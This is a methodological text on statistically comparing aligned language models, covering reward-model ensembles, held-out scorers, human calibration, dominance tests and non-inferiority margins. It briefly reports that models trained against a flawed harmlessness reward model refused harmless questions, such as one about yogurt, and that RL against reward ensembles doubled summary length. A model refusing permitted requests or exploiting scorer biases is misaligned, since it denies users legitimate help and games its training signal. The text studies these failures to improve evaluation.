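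Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) reduces the errors they do not share. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a larger T5 scorer scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds.

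The ensembles did not remove shared biases. For example, reinforcement learning against an ensemble doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual consistency led to short summaries with fewer numbers. In both cases, the individual reward models produced the same change. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, judge the results. PaLM 2 detected more cases than the T5 scorer in which further training made responses worse. A held-out scorer is therefore only a weak check on the training scorer if both learned from the same preference data.

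### Changing the base model and the data

Later work shows that seeds account for only part of the variation between scorers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) still varies only the training run, training ten reward models on the same data and on top of the same frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may come from the arbitrary constants that pairing removes, so we cannot infer from it how often the ten models would disagree about a comparison. Any bias from the shared language model would also not show up as disagreement.

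Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, varied the underlying language model instead. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings, then used them to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

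The Llama and Gemma versions became similar only after training on roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These results show that scorers with the same training data can have different biases, but because they come from one-word answers, they do not show how large the effect would be on the average score of full responses.

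Training data also affect which errors a reward model detects. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The best model from each dataset had almost the same overall score on their benchmark, 69.4 for Tulu and 70.5 for Skywork. But the Tulu model scored 75.4 for detecting factual errors and 76.2 for detecting off-topic answers, while the Skywork model scored 62.5 and 92.3. If A makes fewer factual errors and B stays on topic better, these two reward models could easily rank them in opposite orders.

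Researchers can check how different two reward models are before relying on them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) does this with three reward models and 300 prompts. Each model ranks a set of responses to each prompt, and the disagreement rate between two models is the share of the 45 possible pairs that they put in different orders. UltraRM-13B's disagreement rate was about 10% higher with a Qwen-based Skywork model than with a Llama-based one.

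Averaging over prompts removes response-level error but not scorer-specific error, so the rate at which scorers disagree on single responses doesn't measure how often they reverse a comparison between whole models. Suppose A's true advantage over B is Δ, and the scorer-specific error in the measured advantage is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ(scorer). Even with unlimited prompts, a randomly chosen scorer ranks B above A with probability Φ(−Δ / σ(scorer)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If σ(scorer) is 0.1, this probability is 31% for a true advantage of 0.05, 16% for 0.1 and 2% for 0.2.

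### Re-scoring the MAESTRO comparison

Lee and colleagues tested whether their ranking depended on the scorers. They rescored the responses that every method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness, this time judging each objective with a reward model that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) did much worse. It fine-tunes a model on responses labeled with their reward-model scores, then requests particular scores in the prompt. Under the held-out scorers, its front fell well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC fits its particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them. This is plausible, but RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on this pair of objectives in BeaverTails under the original scorers,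 so the change of scorer cannot explain the whole gap. The results appear only as plotted fronts, so it is hard to tell how much each method lost.

The re-scoring is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead does not come only from errors specific to its training scorers. It is weaker evidence of the lead's size, because one extra scorer per objective gives little information about how the lead would vary across other scorers.

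The experiment also exposed a specific error in the harmlessness reward model used in training. At settings that put most of the weight on harmlessness, the models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. That reward model scored these refusals positively, while the held-out harmlessness reward model scored them negatively.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are genuinely harmful, so refusing is the right response. These prompts avoid the error of rewarding an unnecessary refusal, but they cannot be used to detect a scorer that rewards every refusal. A test set for harmlessness should therefore include some innocent questions.

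In another experiment, they trained with a different reward model for summary quality. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical responses at every preference setting, and its front shrank to a single point. They again attribute this to a lack of conflict between summary quality and faithfulness. But the new reward model agreed with the faithfulness scorer on 43.8% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the old one, which did produce a spread of points. Lack of conflict therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a trade-off appears can depend on which reward model is used to score an objective.

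### Using several scorers

Re-scoring takes little compute because the responses already exist. The scorers should have played no part in training the candidates or choosing checkpoints, and they should differ in both base model and preference data. Ten copies that differ only in seed would capture only seed variation. Researchers should fix the list of scorers before they see any results, so that they can't keep only the ones that favor their method.

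Different scorers use different units, so we can put them on a common scale by dividing each scorer's paired differences by the standard deviation of its scores on one reference model's responses. Pairing already removes the arbitrary constants, so we don't need to adjust for them. The constants do matter when taking the median or minimum of several scorers' raw scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to their training objective to keep the constants near zero.

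We can then treat the scorer as a random factor, which means regarding our scorers as a sample from all those we might reasonably have used. Suppose five scorers put A's advantage in harmlessness at 0.30, 0.12, 0.18, −0.04 and 0.14. The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.122. All five rated the same responses, so their spread does not include the luck of the prompts. With 2,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0 for the paired differences, we add 0.0005 to the variance:

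SE = √(0.122² / 5 + 1.0² / 2,000) = 0.059

With five scorers, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.78, which gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.30. A paper that used only the first scorer would have reported 0.30 ± 0.04.

The method works badly with very few scorers. The table shows the half-width of the interval as a multiple of the standard deviation across scorers, ignoring variation across prompts.

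| Scorers | Multiplier | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |

With fewer than about five scorers, the interval is usually too wide to be useful. It is then better to report each scorer's result separately, with its own error bar for variation in prompts and responses, and to say which conclusions hold under all of them. Two scorers that share a base model or training data provide less information than two independent ones. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models provide only five independent cases for estimating variation due to pretraining.

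An average can also hide a useful disagreement between scorers. In the example, researchers should read the responses where the scorer that gave −0.04 differs most from the others, because it may be the only one that penalizes refusals of innocent questions.

### Calibrating on human labels

Agreement among scorers cannot rule out a bias that they all share. To detect one, we need judgments from outside the group, usually from people. Suppose people compare A's and B's responses on a random subsample of m of the n prompts, and we record each judgment as a number that is positive when A is better. If h̄ is the average human judgment and d̄ the average scorer difference, a calibrated estimate is

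calibrated difference = h̄(m) + λ × [ d̄(n) − d̄(m) ]

The labels in brackets show whether an average covers the subsample or the full set. The formula starts with the human average and corrects it for any luck in which prompts ended up in the subsample. If the scorer finds A's advantage larger on the full set than on the subsample, we adjust the human average upward. The weight λ is the slope from a regression of the human judgments on the scorer's differences, so it also converts the scorer's units into human ones. A constant bias in favor of A appears in both d̄(n) and d̄(m), so it cancels even if every available scorer shares it. Survey statisticians call this a regression estimator, and its variance is approximately

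Var = σ²(human) × [ (1 − ρ²) / m + ρ² / n ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the human judgments and the scorer's paired differences. In an example with 2,000 prompts, 300 have human labels, and the human judgments have a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | about 380 |
| 0.8 | 0.039 | about 660 |

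At a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 automatic scores are worth only about 80 extra human labels. A team can label 100 prompts first, estimate ρ, and decide whether to spend its remaining budget on human labels or on more automatic scoring.

The labeled responses must come from the candidates under comparison. Accuracy on a public benchmark is no substitute, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out preference data and still diverged on the responses that optimization selected. The people who label the responses should also judge each objective separately, without knowing which model wrote which response. Their judgments have biases too. If they favor long answers, for instance, the calibrated estimate will also favor them.

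## Testing whether one model dominates another

Comparing a model with itself shows how easily average scores can make one model falsely appear to dominate another. If the same checkpoint answers the test prompts twice, the two sets of responses, A and B, will almost never have the same average scores, because the sampled responses differ. If A happens to average higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, it appears to dominate B, and the reverse is just as likely.

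With normally distributed errors, the probability that one of the two appears to dominate the other is

P = 2 × [ 1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π) ]

Here r is the correlation between the errors in the two estimated differences. For fixed checkpoints, we estimate it from the paired differences. The bracket is the probability that A is ahead on both objectives, and we double it because B is equally likely to be ahead on both. The result is 50% for r = 0, about 80% for r = 0.8 and about 27% for r = −0.65.

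The formula does not include the number of prompts, so one of two identical models would appear to dominate the other as often with a million prompts as with a hundred. A larger test set makes the differences smaller, but their signs agree just as often.

If two models are equally good on every objective, adding objectives makes it less likely that one will appear to dominate the other by chance. With independent errors, the probability is 25% for three objectives and about 6% for five. It falls more slowly when the errors are positively correlated. If the errors on every pair of objectives have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 50% for three objectives and 33% for five.

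### The claims that data can support

Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the true differences between A and B on the two objectives, positive when A is better. To show that A is better on both, we need to reject the null hypothesis

δ₁ ≤ 0 or δ₂ ≤ 0

in favor of the alternative, δ₁ > 0 and δ₂ > 0. The null hypothesis has to cover every way in which the claim could be false, including a large gain on one objective with a small loss on the other.

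A common mistake is to test δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 instead. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the models differ on at least one objective. Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, discuss the same problem in drug trials, where the objectives are measures of health. They warn that Hotelling's T² test, the standard test of this hypothesis, is two-sided, so it can reject because the treatment is worse. Even some tests designed to detect only improvements can reject when every observed difference is negative.

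Ordinary Pareto dominance is harder to test because it allows ties. If A is more helpful than B and exactly as harmless, A dominates B. If A is even a billionth of a point less harmless, it does not, and no realistic test set could distinguish the two cases. A test that wrongly finds dominance at most 5% of the time in the second case can therefore correctly find it only about 5% of the time in the first. More data doesn't solve this, because there is always a smaller loss that the data cannot rule out.

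This leaves two claims that data can support. We will call them the strict claim and the margin claim:

- The strict claim is that A is better on every objective.
- The margin claim is that A is better on at least one objective and not worse by more than an agreed margin on any.

The agreed margin, called the non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss people have decided in advance to treat as negligible. If it is zero on every objective, the margin claim becomes the strict claim.

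### The intersection-union test

Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) gives a simple test for the strict claim. In Berger's example, a buyer needs upholstery fabric that is sufficiently strong, colorfast and fire-resistant. The buyer tests each property separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

For language models, we divide each estimated difference by its standard error to get a z-score. We make the strict claim if every z-score exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. Statisticians also call this the min test because only the smallest z-score matters.

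The proof that the false-claim rate is at most 5% takes only a few lines. If the strict claim is false, there is at least one objective on which A is not better, say harmlessness. We make the claim only if A passes every test, including the one for harmlessness. Therefore

P(A passes every test) ≤ P(A passes the harmlessness test) ≤ 5%

This holds for any number of objectives and any correlation between their errors. The usual corrections for multiple tests are unnecessary here because they guard against having several chances to succeed, whereas each added objective makes dominance harder to declare.

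The test also doesn't require modeling the objectives jointly. Berger cites an industry standard for upholstery with nine requirements, some about averages and others about the proportion of samples that pass. It would be very difficult to model all nine realistically with a joint distribution, but testing each one is routine. Similarly, we could combine a test of a model's average reward-model score for helpfulness with a test of the proportion of harmful requests it refuses.

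The next table shows how much the test reduces false dominance between two identical models. It counts claims in either direction.

| Correlation of errors | Higher average on both objectives | Both z-scores above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 27% | less than 0.01% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5.0% |

At correlations above 0.8, the right-hand column rises toward 10%, because A and B each have a 5% chance of being falsely declared dominant. A team that would announce dominance in either direction should use 1.96 instead, which keeps the total at or below 5%.

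Suppose A's estimated advantage over B is 0.08 on helpfulness and 0.02 on harmlessness, each with a standard error of 0.03. A dominates B on average scores. But the z-scores are 2.67 and 0.67, so A passes the test for helpfulness and fails the one for harmlessness, and we can't make the strict claim.

A claim about training methods needs a higher threshold when there are few seeds. If the standard errors of 0.03 came from three matched pairs of training runs, the threshold from Student's t distribution would be 2.92, and A would also fail on helpfulness.

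### What the strict claim costs in power

The min test rarely declares dominance between identical models, but it also often misses real dominance. If A's true advantage is 2.5 standard errors on each objective, A passes each test about 80% of the time. With two objectives, it passes both tests about 65% of the time if the errors are independent, about 61% if their correlation is −0.65, and about 73% if it is 0.8. With four objectives and independent errors, A passes all four tests only 42% of the time.

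Tamhane and Dmitrienko calculate how many more patients a trial needs when it must succeed on every measure. Suppose a trial is just large enough for an 80% chance of success on each measure separately. To have an 80% chance of succeeding on both measures when there are two with a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.29 times as many patients. With four weakly correlated measures, it needs 1.58 times as many. By the same ratios, a comparison of two fixed checkpoints planned with 2,000 prompts would need about 2,600 for two measures or 3,200 for four.

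The false-claim rate of the min test reaches 5% only when A has no advantage on one objective and an enormous advantage on all the others. Tamhane and Dmitrienko call this worst case clinically implausible, since treatments rarely have such different effects on related measures of health. They describe several proposals to make the test less conservative, either by restricting the null hypothesis to exclude this case or by controlling the average false-claim rate instead of the maximum.

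These proposals are much less suitable for alignment, where objectives often conflict. For example, moving a preference weight toward helpfulness may well produce a large gain in helpfulness and none in harmlessness. This is the min test's worst case, so we need to guard against it.

### Tests that are more powerful everywhere

Another approach keeps the null hypothesis but accepts more results as evidence of dominance. In *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, Liu and Berger (1995) construct a test that has the same maximum false-claim rate as the standard likelihood-ratio test but more power whenever the claim of dominance is true. Their result covers normally distributed estimates with any known, nonsingular covariance matrix. For two independent objectives, the likelihood-ratio test is the min test.

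This sounds like an improvement at no cost, so it helps to see how it is possible. We can build a simple test of this kind for two independent objectives:

1. Divide the positive z-scores into ten bands, each with a 5% probability when the true difference is zero. The top band is everything above 1.645, and the bottom one runs from 0 to about 0.13.
2. Claim dominance whenever both z-scores fall in the same band.

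If A has no true advantage on harmlessness, the harmlessness score has at most a 5% chance of falling in the same band as the helpfulness score, whichever band that is. The false-claim rate is therefore at most 5%. Every result that passes the min test also passes this one, because both z-scores are then in the top band. Results with both z-scores in the same lower band also pass, so the new test is more powerful.

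But the test gives absurd results. When both z-scores are 0.1, we would declare that A dominates B, although the data show almost no difference. If the second z-score rises to 1.5, we would no longer declare dominance, even though the evidence for A is now stronger.

In *The Emperor's New Tests*, Perlman and Wu (1999) make this objection to a series of such tests, including Liu and Berger's. They agree that the min test is very cautious near equality. When A and B are identical and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly concluding that A dominates is only 0.25%, far below the permitted 5%. The newer tests bring that chance closer to 5% by treating results close to equality as significant. One of Berger's later tests can even lead to the conclusion that every true difference is positive when every observed difference is negative. Perlman and Wu report that Berger described that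 test as counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest.

Perlman and Wu conclude that a test with more power at the same false-claim rate is not better if its results don't fit the evidence. This is convincing for language models, because checkpoints and neighboring preference settings often nearly tie. They add that the newer tests might make sense to someone who was sure in advance that the models were not nearly equal, but few evaluators could be sure of that.

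Berger's 1980 report supports the same choice. A test is monotone if improving a result can never turn a pass into a failure. The min test is the most powerful monotone test under certain conditions, which independent normal estimates with known variances satisfy. Under those conditions, any test with more power everywhere must sometimes turn a pass into a failure when a result improves, as in the band example.

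### Testing the margin claim

The margin claim is often closer to what a developer wants to know. If A is clearly more helpful, the developer may be willing to release it without proof that it is also more harmless, as long as any loss of harmlessness is negligible.

Write ε for the margin on an objective. We show non-inferiority by testing whether δ > −ε, so we add the margin to the estimated difference before dividing by the standard error. Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe a test by Tamhane and Logan (2004) that has two requirements:

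- Every non-inferiority z-score must exceed the ordinary threshold of 1.645.
- At least one superiority z-score, calculated without the margin, must exceed a higher threshold. For two objectives, this is 1.96.

The non-inferiority requirement needs no correction because, as Berger's proof shows, A has to pass on every objective. The superiority requirement does need one, because A can meet it by passing on any one objective. If two models were identical, their errors were independent across two objectives, and we used a critical value of 1.645 for both, A would pass on at least one objective 9.75% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the objectives, so with two objectives each is tested at 2.5%, which corresponds to a critical value of 1.96. Each requirement can use the full 5%, because A must meet both.

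With a margin of 0.05 on each objective, our example gives these z-scores:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Non-inferiority z-score | 4.33 | 2.33 | both above 1.645 |
| Superiority z-score | 2.67 | 0.67 | at least one above 1.96 |

A meets both requirements, so we can claim that it is better on at least one objective and no more than 0.05 worse on either. A follow-up procedure by Logan and Tamhane (2008) identifies the objectives on which A is better. With two objectives, once the overall claim has passed, we can compare each superiority z-score with 1.645, and only helpfulness exceeds it.

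Tamhane and Dmitrienko apply the same test to an Alzheimer's trial with 328 patients, using a test of cognition and a clinician's impression of change as the two measures. The superiority scores were 2.45 for cognition and 1.65 for the clinician's impression. The strict claim failed because the second score was below 1.97, the threshold at the 2.5% level customary in drug trials. With margins of 0.8 and 0.1 on the two scales, the non-inferiority scores were 3.43 and 2.47. The margin claim passed, with superiority shown only for cognition.

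If a team states in advance which objective A should improve, it can test superiority on that objective alone, with a critical value of 1.645. Teams can often do this because a new method is usually designed to improve a specific objective.

Meeting the superiority requirement alone is enough to show that B does not dominate A. In the example, 2.67 exceeds 1.96, so we can draw this conclusion even though we cannot show that A is better on both objectives. To show that neither model dominates the other, we would need evidence that each is better on a different objective.

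### Refinements of the margin test

Requiring 1.96 for superiority can lead to a contradiction. If both superiority z-scores are 1.8, A passes the strict test, which requires 1.645 on both, but fails the margin test, which requires 1.96 on at least one. We can avoid this by counting a pass on the strict test as a pass on the margin test too. With two identical models and independent errors, the false-claim rate is still at most 5%.

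Another solution is to combine the evidence from all the objectives. Bloch and colleagues (2001) did this with the two-sided T² statistic. *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints* (Perlman and Wu, 2004) replaces it with a one-sided likelihood-ratio statistic, so that losses do not count as evidence of superiority. For two independent objectives with known standard errors, this statistic is the sum of the squares of the positive superiority z-scores, and its 5% threshold is 4.23. Two z-scores of 1.8 give 6.48, well above the threshold. The test suits a model with moderate gains on every objective, but the threshold depends on the correlation between the objectives and is harder to calculate.

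The threshold of 1.96 is also higher than necessary, because a false margin claim must pass the non-inferiority tests too. Tamhane and Logan proposed a lower threshold that accounts for this. They estimate it with the bootstrap, which recomputes results on resampled data. If the errors in our example are independent, we can calculate the threshold directly. It is about 1.63, and would be about 1.95 if the margin were very wide.

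The threshold for superiority therefore depends on the margin for non-inferiority. Tamhane and Dmitrienko report that Röhmel and colleagues (2006) objected to this because they saw no clinical reason for it. Logan and Tamhane (2008) replied that passing a tighter non-inferiority test makes it more believable that the treatment is superior somewhere. The dependence does little harm if the margin is fixed in advance. Otherwise, a team could try several margins until the superiority test passed, so the fixed threshold of 1.96 is safer.

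Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority*, use one threshold for both requirements. False claims are most likely when A has no advantage on any objective, or when A is worse by exactly the margin on one objective and far better on the rest. They calculate an upper bound on the false-claim rate in each situation and find the lowest threshold that keeps both bounds at or below 5%. In our example, with independent errors, this threshold is about 1.65.

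They report more power than several alternatives in simulations, including when the margins are close to zero. However, when the margin is exactly zero, their formula gives a threshold of 1.96 on every objective, while Berger's test of the same strict claim uses only 1.645. Their method is therefore a poor choice for very small margins, whatever its advantages at moderate ones.

For most model comparisons, the simple thresholds of 1.645 and 1.96 are good enough. If the conclusion depends on which one is used, adding prompts or seeds will usually help more than refining the test.

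### Choosing the margin

The margin affects the result more than any of these refinements. In our example, the lower 95% confidence bound for harmlessness is 0.02 − 1.645 × 0.03, or about −0.029, so A is non-inferior only if the margin exceeds about 0.029. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing this bound could choose whether A passed.

Someone who would be affected by the loss should therefore choose the margin before anyone sees the scores. For a product, this might be the team responsible for safety after release. The people who developed A are a poor choice because a wide margin makes their model look better. Authors can also report the lower confidence bound for every objective, so that readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own.

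Margins can differ between objectives. A developer might accept a loss of 0.1 in humor but none in harmlessness. With a margin of zero on harmlessness, A would have to be demonstrably more harmless to pass.

It is hard to judge whether a loss in reward-model units is negligible. If the scorer was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, and its scores are well calibrated and have not been rescaled, we can convert the loss into a win rate. A response that scores 0.05 lower than another should win 48.8% of comparisons with it, instead of the 50% expected from equal scores. People may find this easier to judge than a loss of 0.05 points. For other scorers, human ratings of responses at different scores can help people judge whether a loss matters.

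The margin also determines how much data we need. Suppose the standard error is 0.03 and the margin is 0.05. If A and B are truly equal on harmlessness, A passes the non-inferiority test only about half the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% requires a standard error of about 0.02, which takes 2.2 times as many prompts if prompts and responses are the only source of error. If that is too expensive, the team should say that the test is likely to be inconclusive rather than widen the margin to fit the budget, which would defeat the margin's purpose.

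Even a well-chosen margin weakens the meaning of dominance. Suppose A is truly 0.03 better than B on helpfulness and 0.03 worse on harmlessness, and the standard errors are tiny. With a margin of 0.05, A is better on one objective and non-inferior on both, but so is B. Both models therefore pass the margin test against each other, although two models cannot Pareto-dominate each other. A paper that relies on this test should state the margin and not just say that A dominates B.

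Small losses can also accumulate. If each new version of a model loses 0.04 on harmlessness, it stays within a 0.05 margin of the previous version, but after five updates the model is 0.20 worse than the original. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor would reveal the accumulated loss.

### The probability that A dominates B

To calculate the probability that A dominates B, we need Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing how plausible different true values were before we saw the data. A z-score above 1.645 therefore does not mean that A has a 95% probability of being better.

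The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all true differences as equally plausible. Each true difference then has a normal distribution centered on its estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. In our example, the probability that A is better is 99.6% for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. If the errors are independent, the probability that A is better on both is

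0.996 × 0.748 = 0.745

The probability that A dominates B is therefore about 74%, the probability that B dominates A is about 0.1%, and the probability that neither dominates is about 25%. The correlation hardly matters because almost all the uncertainty is about harmlessness. With a margin of 0.05, the probability that A satisfies the margin claim is about 99%.

The min test limits how often false claims of dominance occur over many uses, whereas the posterior probability is the probability of dominance given these data and the prior. A posterior probability of 74% may be useful to a company that must release one of the two models today, but a paper needs stronger evidence to state dominance as a finding.

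Requiring a 95% posterior probability of dominance would be stricter than the min test. With independent errors and two equal z-scores, each z-score would need to reach about 1.95. Two z-scores of 1.7 pass the min test but give only a 91% probability of dominance.

The choice of prior can noticeably change the probability of dominance. Very large differences between models are usually less plausible than small ones. If we instead expect true differences of around 0.03, and so use a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03 on each objective, the probability of dominance in our example falls from 74% to 66%. Authors should therefore state their prior and show how much the probability changes under another reasonable one.

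Exact ties also have probability zero under a continuous prior, so ordinary and strict dominance are equally probable. An analyst who thinks an exact tie is possible, for example because a training change had no effect, has to give ties a nonzero probability in the prior.

### Dominance between whole distributions

Everything so far concerns average scores, which can hide rare failures. Suppose A scores 5 for harmlessness on 99 prompts in 100 and −20 on the other, while B always scores 4. A has the higher average, 4.75 against 4, but many developers would choose B.

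First-order stochastic dominance compares whole score distributions. On a single objective, A dominates B in this sense if, for every cutoff, A is no more likely than B to score below it. A fails here because it sometimes scores below 0 and B never does. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) explains that first-order dominance means anyone who prefers higher scores would prefer A, however much more they value one score than another. The paper also uses second-order dominance, which compares the average of the worst 1% of scores, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. It represents the preferences of people who like higher scores and dislike risk.

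They combine eight automatic measures into one score for each response and rank models on 5,000 examples. Flan-T5 came close to last in their stochastic-dominance rankings but sixth by average win rate, the usual method for benchmarks. They attribute the difference to failures that the win rate does not reflect.

Combining the measures first discards some information about which scores occur together. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, keep each response's scores as a vector. Given the same number of responses from each model, A dominates B if we can pair the responses one-to-one so that A's response is at least as good as B's on every objective in every pair. The paired responses do not have to answer the same prompt.

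A small example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose B's two responses score (1, 2) and (4, 3) for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| A's two responses | A's averages | Can we match them so that A is never worse? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (4, 4) | 3 and 3 | Yes |
| (2, 4) and (4, 2) | 3 and 3 | No |

Both versions of A have the same set of scores on each objective, and so the same averages. But in the second version, neither of A's responses is at least as good as B's (4, 3) on both objectives. A user who needs each answer to be both helpful and harmless has reason to care about this difference.

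Exact dominance is very hard to establish from a sample because it has to hold everywhere in the distribution, including in the extreme tails. Both papers therefore measure how far A is from dominating. In its basic form, the violation ratio of Rioux and colleagues works as follows:

1. Find the matching that makes A's total shortfall as small as possible, where the shortfall counts only the objectives on which A is worse.
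2. Find the matching that makes the total difference in either direction as small as possible.
3. Divide the first total by the second.

A ratio of 0 means A dominates completely, and a ratio of 1 means B does. If we square the differences, the second version of A in the table has a shortfall of 1 and a total difference of 6, so its violation ratio is 0.17. To show "almost" dominance, we need an estimated ratio that is below a chosen limit by more than sampling error would explain. We have to set this limit in advance, as with a non-inferiority margin.

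The basic ratio becomes hard to estimate as the number of objectives grows. Rioux and colleagues add a smoothing term that makes the ratio easier to estimate and faster to compute, and they prove that the bootstrap gives valid confidence intervals for the smoothed version.

They tested the method on 12 language models that had answered the same 5,000 instructions, using nine automatic measures of answer quality. They compared every pair of models in both directions, corrected for the number of comparisons, and combined the results into a ranking. Their reference was a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments of the same answers. The method agreed with this reference better than two methods that first combine the nine measures into one score, and it needed relatively few samples. They suggest that it agrees better because it captures how the measures depend on one another.

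That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The smoothed ratio measures shortfall with a logistic curve, and the setting they used makes the curve almost straight for score differences of a few units. If it were exactly straight, the total shortfall would depend only on the averages, no matter how the responses were matched. Depending on how the measures were scaled, the ranking may therefore depend more on averages than on the shape of the distributions. Their theory also treats the two models' scores as independent samples, so it does not use the fact that both models answered the same prompts.

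The experiment also shows how well the method ranks models, but a ranking doesn't establish that one model dominates another. The method can rank models without choosing a limit by using each model's average violation ratio against all the others. Some model will then come first even if none comes close to dominating the rest.

Whether to compare averages or distributions depends on how people value individual responses. If A has the higher average on every objective, it is better for anyone who judges a model by a weighted sum of its average scores, whatever positive weights they use. If A has multivariate stochastic dominance, it is better for anyone who prefers higher scores, including someone for whom one terrible answer outweighs a hundred slightly better ones. This condition is much harder to satisfy, and A can fail it even when we know both averages exactly. For a model that will answer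 dangerous questions, separately testing the rate of very low harmlessness scores may be more practical. We can add that rate to the min test as another objective, at the same 5% level.

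## Comparing many candidates at once

Suppose ten models are identical, with equal true means on helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another, so all ten belong on the true front. But if we score each one with independent noise, an average of only about 2.9 will be on the observed front. The other seven or so will look dominated, and a researcher who trusts the observed front will wrongly discard them.

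The figure of 2.9 is the tenth harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10. We can derive it in four steps:

1. Sort the ten models by estimated helpfulness, highest first.
2. Only a model higher in the list can dominate a given model, because those below it scored lower on helpfulness. A model is therefore on the observed front exactly when its harmlessness score beats those of all the models above it.
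3. The models are identical and the two kinds of noise are independent, so a model's place in the list tells us nothing about its harmlessness score. Among the first k models, each is equally likely to have the highest one. The k-th model therefore has it with probability 1/k.
4. Add these probabilities for k = 1 to 10.

*Extremes and Records* (2019) uses the last two steps to count how often a random sequence sets a new record. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) describes the sorting step that turns a question about fronts into one about records.

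The same argument works for three objectives. We sort by one of them, and the k-th model is on the front if no model above it dominates it on the other two. We showed that the expected number of models on a two-objective front is the k-th harmonic number, Hₖ, when there are k equal models. The k-th model is therefore on that front with probability Hₖ/k. Adding these probabilities for ten models gives an expected 5.1 models on the three-objective front. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives the general version of this step, which we can repeat for each added objective.

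| Objectives | Expected front, 10 equal models | Expected front, 100 equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 43.9 |

Adding prompts doesn't change these figures, just as it didn't with two identical models. Scoring every model on the same prompts doesn't help either, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all ten scores together and leaves their order unchanged.

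Fill and Sun prove that the expected front can include anywhere from one model to all of them, depending on the correlation between the objectives. One model dominates the other nine if each model's two errors are always equal, while all ten stay on the front if the errors are always opposite. A long, smooth observed front can therefore come from noise alone.

With many objectives, almost every model is on the observed front, so being there is weak evidence that a model is good. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that among n equally good models with independent objectives, dominated models become rare once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.9 × ln n, which is between six and seven for ten models. With seven objectives, a given model beats another equally good one on all of them with probability 1/128. Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, so we expect only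 0.7 apparent cases of dominance.

### The correction depends on the claim

Adding candidates, like adding objectives, requires a correction only if it gives us more ways to make the claim. The next table applies this to ten candidates and two objectives, with an overall error rate of 5%.

| Claim | What has to pass | Correct for | Threshold for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominates all nine baselines | Both objectives, against every baseline | Nothing | 1.645 |
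| A dominates at least one baseline | Both objectives, against some baseline | 9 baselines | 2.54 |
| No rival dominates A | At least one objective, against every rival | 2 objectives | 1.96 |
| These are all the dominance relations we can show | Both objectives, for each relation claimed | 90 ordered pairs | 3.26 |

The claim that A dominates all nine baselines is hard to establish because A has to pass all 18 tests. But since A must pass every one, Berger's proof for two models also covers this claim, and each test can use the ordinary threshold.

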